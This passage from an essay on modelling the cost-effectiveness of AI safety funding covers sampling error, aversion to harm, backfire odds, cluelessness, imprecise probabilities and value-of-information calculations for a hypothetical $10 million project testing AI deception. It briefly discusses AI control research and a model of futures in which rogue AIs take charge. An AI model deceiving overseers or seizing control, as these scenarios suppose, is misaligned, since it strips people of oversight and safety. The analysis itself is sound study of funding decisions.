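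The last method is usually the best. The modeller already knows that the project lowers risk by a net 0.1 basis points, so there is no need to simulate rare catastrophes. Each run can draw a value for the future and multiply it by 0.1 basis points. In a realistic model, the change in risk also depends on uncertain inputs and varies between runs, so the modeller would need more runs, but still far fewer than billions. A funder who wants to know how likely the project is to cause a catastrophe can calculate that directly too.

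After users asked for larger samples, developers at Rethink Priorities (2023) said they would soon let people run billions of samples and were adding direct calculations where they could. Michael Dickens, who had helped build the tool, wrote code for direct calculations in his spare time after the launch. He found it fairly easy to simplify formulas by hand but much harder to write a general method that worked for any distribution a user might choose. He hadn't tried to run the full tool on his code, because so much of the tool represented distributions as lists of random draws. A modeller who starts from scratch can avoid this problem by keeping each event's probability separate from its value.

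Duffy's results also show signs of sampling error. Scenarios 1 and 2 are identical except that successes and backfires are twice as large in scenario 2, so its score should be about twice as high, but the published score is 3.6 times as high. Scenario 5 scores higher than scenario 4, although it lowers risk by slightly less on average. The three falls of 47%, 50% and 53% should also have been the same. None of this affects her main conclusions, but it would matter to a funder choosing between scenarios 4 and 5. Using the same random draws for every scenario would make these comparisons more reliable, because a lucky draw would then raise both scores.

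Running the model more times reduces sampling error, but it doesn't improve the inputs. Even a very precise average from a billion runs still depends on someone's guess that the chance of harm is 30%.

### Aversion to making things worse

Projects that look good on average can score below zero once a model includes a small aversion to doing harm. Duffy applied two rules, both set to low levels of aversion, that give extra weight to cases where the money achieves nothing or causes a catastrophe. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a companion report from Rethink Priorities, explains the rules. At the level Duffy used for one of them, a person would give up saving ten people for certain to gamble on saving 1,000 only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of success, whereas someone who cared only about averages would accept 1%. Under both rules, all seven scenarios with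 a 45% chance of harm scored below zero, and scenario 12, one of the three best on average, became the worst. Most of the scenarios with a 10% chance of harm stayed positive. When Duffy instead counted changes in the probability of catastrophe, rather than catastrophes averted or caused, scenarios 3, 5 and 8 stayed positive. Only the scenarios with a 45% chance of harm that also had an 80% chance of no effect turned negative, at the higher of two levels of caution.

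Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this kind of aversion conflicts with benevolence, because it concerns the funder's own record and not how well the world goes. Suppose that, without a project, the world will be worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. The project would turn the 10 into 0 and the 0 into 11. It leaves the chance of the bad outcome at 50% and makes the good outcome better, so anyone who cares only about the world should want it. A funder who is averse to doing harm may still refuse, because the project has a 50% chance of making things worse by 10. When Duffy instead used a rule averse to bad states of the world, all twelve scenarios stayed positive unless she also added a strong distrust of uncertain probabilities. Scores that penalise harm are therefore useful alongside the plain average, but a funder who uses them alone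 may turn down projects that would make the world safer.

### Tests to ask for

Someone judging a model of AI safety work can ask the modeller for a few things:

- The break-even relative harm, both against doing nothing and against the best other use of the money.
- A table that varies the probability of a good effect and the relative harm together, including a column in which a backfire is larger than a success.
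- The chance of harm in the futures that supply most of the expected value, or at least how high it would have to be there to reverse the result.
- The number of simulated catastrophes averted and caused, and the standard error of the average. If a project averts twice as many as it causes and all are equally bad, 100 of them still leave a standard error of 30%.
- The result with no weight on the far future. If the sign changes, the verdict depends on the far future.

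The second of these is the most useful for the effort, since a spreadsheet can produce it in minutes.

Methods for testing global health models need some adjustment for AI safety. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* proposes routine sensitivity checks and, in some cases, reporting the 25th and 75th percentiles from a simple Monte Carlo simulation. For malaria nets, those percentiles show how uncertain the estimate is. For the large AI project in the 2023 tool, both would be zero, because more than 99.6% of runs showed no difference. A better approach is to average over whether a catastrophe happens and report the percentiles of the *expected* effect as the inputs vary. If the 25th percentile is negative, the project does net harm in expectation under at least a quarter of the plausible combinations of inputs.

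GiveWell is also concerned about the optimizer's curse, in which a funder who picks the highest-scoring projects tends to pick ones whose scores are too high by mistake. Leaving out a harm inflates a project's score, so the projects at the top of a ranking are more likely than the rest to have harms that nobody entered. The modeller should run the backfire tests on every project before choosing, because testing only the winner or only the losers would distort the ranking.

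Rethink Priorities is preparing a fuller sensitivity analysis of its 2026 model and, according to its methodology page, is also studying how much its judgement calls matter. The AI fund would be a good place to start because its estimated harms nearly cancel its benefits. A small change to how the model treats backfire could decide whether a risk-neutral donor would give it any money.

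## When even the direction of the effect is in doubt

Every model so far needs a number for the chance that a project does good if it has any effect. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks this number is barely above 50% for most AI work. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested that the odds had improved to about 60 to 40 for work such as interpretability and security. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49" and would look closer to 50/50 as people learned more.

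Karnofsky described several ways for good work to do harm. A promising alignment technique might draw researchers away from another that would have worked. Methods for controlling AI systems might help a person seize power. A safety researcher might annoy the wrong person at the wrong time. He still considers AI safety a great cause to work in.

### What odds of 51 to 49 imply

If a backfire is as large as a success, the bracket in the backfire formula becomes q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. When q is 51%, this equals 0.02, so the project's net benefit is 2% of its gross benefit (what it would achieve if all its effects were good). For the $10 million deception tests, the gross benefit was two basis points.

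| Probability of a good effect | Share of gross benefit left | Expected reduction (basis points) | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | – |
| 51% | 2% | 0.04 | $250 million |
| 52% | 4% | 0.08 | $125 million |
| 60% | 20% | 0.4 | $25 million |

A one-point error in the odds either doubles the result or wipes it out.

Even 2% can be worth funding. With eight billion people at stake, 0.04 basis points is 32,000 lives in expectation, or about $310 a life, compared with the $4,000 that Hazem assumes for GiveWell's charities. The tests would match those charities if the probability that they help were just 50.08%. The funder therefore needs to know that probability to within a tenth of a percentage point to tell which side of 50% it lies on. Funders of AI safety rarely learn the result of even one project, and telling 51% from 50% with 95% confidence would take the results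 of about 9,600 independent projects.

The odds are less alarming if a backfire does less harm than a success does good. With a relative harm of 0.3, a project with a 51% chance of a good effect keeps 36% of its gross benefit. Karnofsky was also considering effects over the next several billion years, and he agreed that 60 to 40 was more reasonable for people with narrower aims.

Doubt about the direction of the effect complicates the usual practice of multiplying one estimate of risk reduction by a larger and larger future. Suppose that looking further ahead makes the value at stake five times as large but lowers the probability that the work helps from 60% to 51%. If the work would otherwise do equal harm, its net expected benefit falls from 20% of the value at stake to 2%, so even with five times as much at stake, the expected value halves.

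### Simple and complex cluelessness

A more basic objection is that the evidence doesn't support 51%, or any other single number. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes the cases where this matters from those where it doesn't.

Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and everything those children go on to do. These effects don't fade with time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out. Similarly, in a random walk of equal steps forwards and backwards, the average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. But for every way that helping her could lead to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible way that *not* helping her could. The expected value of these effects is therefore zero, and a model can ignore them. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

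In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but the reasons aren't symmetrical and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is malaria nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, which could have a larger effect than the benefit to the children themselves, and there are serious arguments both that this change is good and that it is bad.

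The dispute over human feedback has the same structure. Christiano had reasons to think it would help people supervise AI systems, and Habryka to think it had set off a commercial race. These arguments rest on different considerations, so symmetry doesn't justify assigning even odds to benefit and harm.

### A range instead of a number

Philosophers often represent this kind of doubt with imprecise probabilities. They use a set of probabilities that all fit the evidence instead of a single probability. In a simple model, the set is a range.

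Suppose the harms a modeller has listed imply a 60% chance that the deception tests do good if developers use them. Allowing for harms that nobody has listed might lower this to as little as 45%. If a success and a backfire each have an effect of 2 basis points, the expected effect ranges from 2 × (0.45 − 0.55) = −0.2 basis points to 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 basis points, so it could be negative or positive.

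| Relative harm | Expected reduction at 45% | Expected reduction at 60% | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.96 | positive |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.56 | positive |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | indefinite |
| 2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | negative |

The sign of the effect is in doubt only when the relative harm is between 0.82 and 1.5. Outside that range, a modeller can say whether the tests help without choosing a probability.

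A Monte Carlo simulation hides this result. If the probability is drawn uniformly from 45% to 60%, it averages 52.5%, and the simulation gives a benefit of 0.1 basis points. But this assumes that every value in the range is equally likely, which is as precise a claim as the single number it replaced. The cluelessness factor in the Cross-Cause Fund model doesn't show the range either, because it only scales the effect down.

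An indefinite sign also differs from a tie. If funding and not funding the tests were exactly equal, a guaranteed extra benefit of 0.1 basis points from funding would settle the choice. But when the estimate ranges from −0.2 to 0.4 basis points, the same benefit shifts the range to between −0.1 and 0.5, which still leaves the sign indefinite.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing in this situation, none of which settles what the funder should do with the $10 million. A permissive rule allows any option unless another is better at every probability in the range, so the funder may either fund the tests or refuse. A strict rule allows an option only if no other is better at any probability, so both choices are wrong. Under the third rule, there is no fact about whether funding the tests is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable,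 but isn't sure the discomfort is rational, since people choose careers and have children under similar doubt.

### Consequences that nobody has thought of

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that these ranges should be much wider. He is writing for people who want to count all consequences equally, however distant, and he thinks that for them no available action comes out better than any other.

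The argument has two parts. First, descriptions such as "misaligned AI takes over" cover very different worlds, some much worse than others. Second, there may be possibilities that nobody has thought of, and the known ones aren't a random sample of them all, because people notice what interests them, and people who like to act may find reasons for acting. Nobody knows the overall direction of these biases.

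DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, research on how to safely get useful work out of AI systems even if they are hostile. His model has four futures, in which rogue AIs, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or none of these take charge. It multiplies the change in each future's probability by that future's value.

| Assumption that changes | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
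| Value of a future under benevolent humans, if one under rogue AIs is worth 0.7 | 2.0, for a total of +0.0058 | 0.2, for a total of −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance that rogue AIs take charge | Falls by 0.5 points, for a total of +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points, for a total of −0.0045 |
| Where the 0.2 points removed from a rogue AI future go | All to benevolent humans, for a total of +0.0010 | Four fifths to "none of these", for a total of −0.0003 |

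He says he made the numbers up, and argues that narrower ranges would be even more arbitrary. The table shows how easily the sign can change, but it doesn't rule out narrowing the ranges through research. The first row matters only to someone who thinks the world might be better off under rogue AIs than under benevolent humans. In a model that counts only whether people alive today survive, that comparison hardly matters. The other two rows still apply, but they describe ordinary ways of causing harm, such as complacency at AI companies or a race that ends in war, and a modeller can look for evidence about those.

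*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 forum competition for critiques of the argument, objects that it is unclear where a trustworthy best guess ends and cluelessness begins. DiGiovanni's own *Cluelessness* (2026) sets the threshold at the point where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Modellers who reject his conclusion can still use this threshold by changing those choices, running the model again and checking whether the sign changes.

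### Setting aside the effects one can't judge

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al. (2025) propose leaving out the effects one is clueless about and basing the decision on the rest.

Their example compares two donations. Malaria nets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise have died, and a charity that grants wishes is worth 1 unit to a sick child, so the nets are ten times as valuable if future generations are ignored. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% with the wish but anywhere from 30% to 80% with the nets, because saving lives may increase the population. Including future generations, the wish is worth 1 − 30 + 35 = 6 units, and the nets are worth between −60 and 15.

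The team develops two versions. One, bottom-up bracketing, removes each person for whom the better option is unclear. It can select an option that is worse in total whatever happens. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives either Bob or Cat 10, depending on an event of unknown probability. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat gets nothing under A. B's total is always higher, by 20 to 11. But nobody can say which option is better for Bob or for Cat, so the rule removes both and selects A because it is better for Ann.

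Top-down bracketing avoids this by finding the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here, that group is all three people, so it recommends B. Both versions can still rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The team shows how to stop such cycles from leading someone to give up value for nothing, but suspects that its method sometimes fails to recommend gathering useful information.

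The team expects bracketing to favour causes that help people soon. AI safety might still qualify if it clearly helped people alive today. But it is unclear whether the deception tests would help or harm those people, so bracketing would exclude both them and future generations. The $10 million would then go to something like malaria nets, where it would save 2,500 lives. A participant in the forum discussion of *Bracketing cluelessness* similarly doubted that AI work could beat the best animal welfare projects once the far future was left out.

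The result also depends on how the modeller groups the effects, and DiGiovanni thinks the choice is arbitrary. The team groups them by person, or by region of space and time. A modeller who grouped them by route could keep the benefit of catching deception, because its direction is clear, and drop capabilities spillover, because some people think faster progress is good. The model would then once again include no harm. Bracketing by route is therefore a mistake for backfire, since it makes a project look better when its harms are hard to judge.

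### Reasons to use a number anyway

Nate Soares has argued that every decision is a bet, so people act on some probability even if they don't want to. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give them a reason to choose one option over another. He is right about a single decision. A funder who will pay up to $20 million per basis point and buys the tests is acting as if the probability of a good effect were at least 62.5%. We can't tell from the purchase whether the funder's figure is 63% or 90%, and the purchase isn't evidence that either is correct.

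Soares's argument has more force when a funder makes many decisions. Wiblin pointed out that preventing an AI takeover usually calls for tighter control over who can build AI, while preventing a human takeover calls for spreading access. Suppose a second project does harm exactly where the tests do good, and good where they do harm, but also brings a guaranteed benefit of 0.1 basis points. Its expected benefit runs from 0.3 basis points at the low end of the probability range to −0.3 at the high end. A funder who judged each project alone could reject both because each might be harmful in expectation, although together they lower risk by 0.1 basis points at every probability in the range. Anyone using a single probability would fund at least one of them. A funder who uses ranges should therefore evaluate projects together as well as separately.

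Another reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni objects that this stops being true as soon as somebody discovers a new harm, because the discovery is evidence about what else people have missed. How much this matters depends on the size of the unknown effects. At a 60% probability of a good effect, the tests have an expected benefit of 0.4 basis points. If unknown effects typically change risk by ten basis points, they erase this benefit once 52% of them are harmful. If they typically change it by one basis point, 70% of them would have to be harmful. It is therefore safer to assume that unknown effects cancel for a small project judged over a few decades than for one judged over the whole future.

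In the comments on DiGiovanni's essay, Robi Rahman replied that if people knew which way estimates lean, they could correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions. For AI safety projects, though, estimates seem more likely to be too favourable, because modellers probably overlook harms more often than benefits. This is a reason to lower the probability of a good effect, but not to stop estimating it.

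Doing nothing is just as uncertain. If funding the tests would do something between raising risk by 0.2 basis points and lowering it by 0.4, then refusing them, compared with funding them, would do something between lowering risk by 0.2 and raising it by 0.4. DiGiovanni agrees that inaction has no special status. The rule "if in doubt, don't" therefore fails, but that doesn't show that funding is better. A funder who refuses could spend the $10 million on malaria nets instead, but Greaves's argument about population applies to nets too. A funder who ignores the distant effects of nets should also ignore those of the tests.

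*A case for ignoring unawareness*, another competition entry, suggests that people may as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right they have no good reason to choose anything. DiGiovanni answers that they may have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion. For example, a funder who also cares about helping particular people today has a reason to prefer nets, though a purely impartial funder does not.

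### What a modeller can do

The simplest step is to report the range over which the sign of the effect holds. For the tests, a modeller could write that they lower risk if the probability of a good effect is above 50%, that the plausible range is 45% to 60%, and that they lower risk throughout that range if a backfire is less than 0.82 times as large as a success. Two thirds of the range is above 50%, but it would be wrong to conclude that the tests have a two-in-three chance of being worthwhile, because that again treats every value as equally likely.

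The modeller can also estimate how much it would be worth to find out whether the tests would do good or harm before spending the $10 million. Suppose again that the funder values a basis point at $20 million. If the tests would do good when used, funding them gains 2 × $20 million − $10 million = $30 million. If they would do harm, funding them loses $50 million. Even with a 60% chance of doing good, the expected value is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 50 = −$2 million, so without more information the funder should refuse.

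A study that revealed the sign for certain would let the funder buy the tests only if they were good. It would be worth between 0.45 × 30 = $13.5 million and 0.6 × 30 = $18 million. Real studies make mistakes. If a study is right with probability a, whichever way the truth lies, and the funder buys the tests only after a favourable result, its value in millions of dollars is

a × q × 30 − (1 − a) × (1 − q) × 50

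or zero if this is negative, because the funder would then ignore the study.

| Chance that the study is right | Value if q is 45% | Value if q is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $13.5 million | $18 million |
| 80% | $5.3 million | $10.4 million |
| 70% | $1.2 million | $6.6 million |
| 60% | $0 | $2.8 million |

A $3 million study that is right 80% of the time is worth paying for at every probability in the range, although the project itself is not. Delay reduces the study's value. If waiting for the results reduced the tests' effect, good or bad, by a quarter, the study would be worth between $2.8 million and $6.4 million, which at the low end is less than it costs.

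Such a study might be a trial at one AI company to see whether staff drop other precautions once they have the tests, and whether engineers use the findings to build stronger systems. No trial could settle Karnofsky's doubts about the next billion years. The calculation is therefore useful to a funder who is mainly unsure what developers will do, but of little use to one who wonders whether human control of the future is good at all.

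Redesigning the project may be cheaper than studying it. If the nonprofit shares its technical findings only with developers' safety teams, and a third of the would-be backfires then have no effect, the expected reduction becomes 2 × [q − (1 − q) × 2/3]. This is positive across the whole range, rising from 0.17 basis points when q is 45% to 0.67 when q is 60%.

This version is also better than the original at every probability in the range, which both DiGiovanni and Kollin et al. require before calling one option better than another. DiGiovanni would probably answer that secrecy has unknown effects too. It also has a known drawback, which is that fewer outside researchers could find flaws in the tests, but the expected effect stays positive as long as secrecy prevents less than about 18% of the successes. A positive effect may still be too small to justify the price. Even if secrecy prevents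 no successes, the redesigned tests deliver half a basis point for $10 million only when the probability of a good effect is at least 55%, so the funder may want the trial as well.
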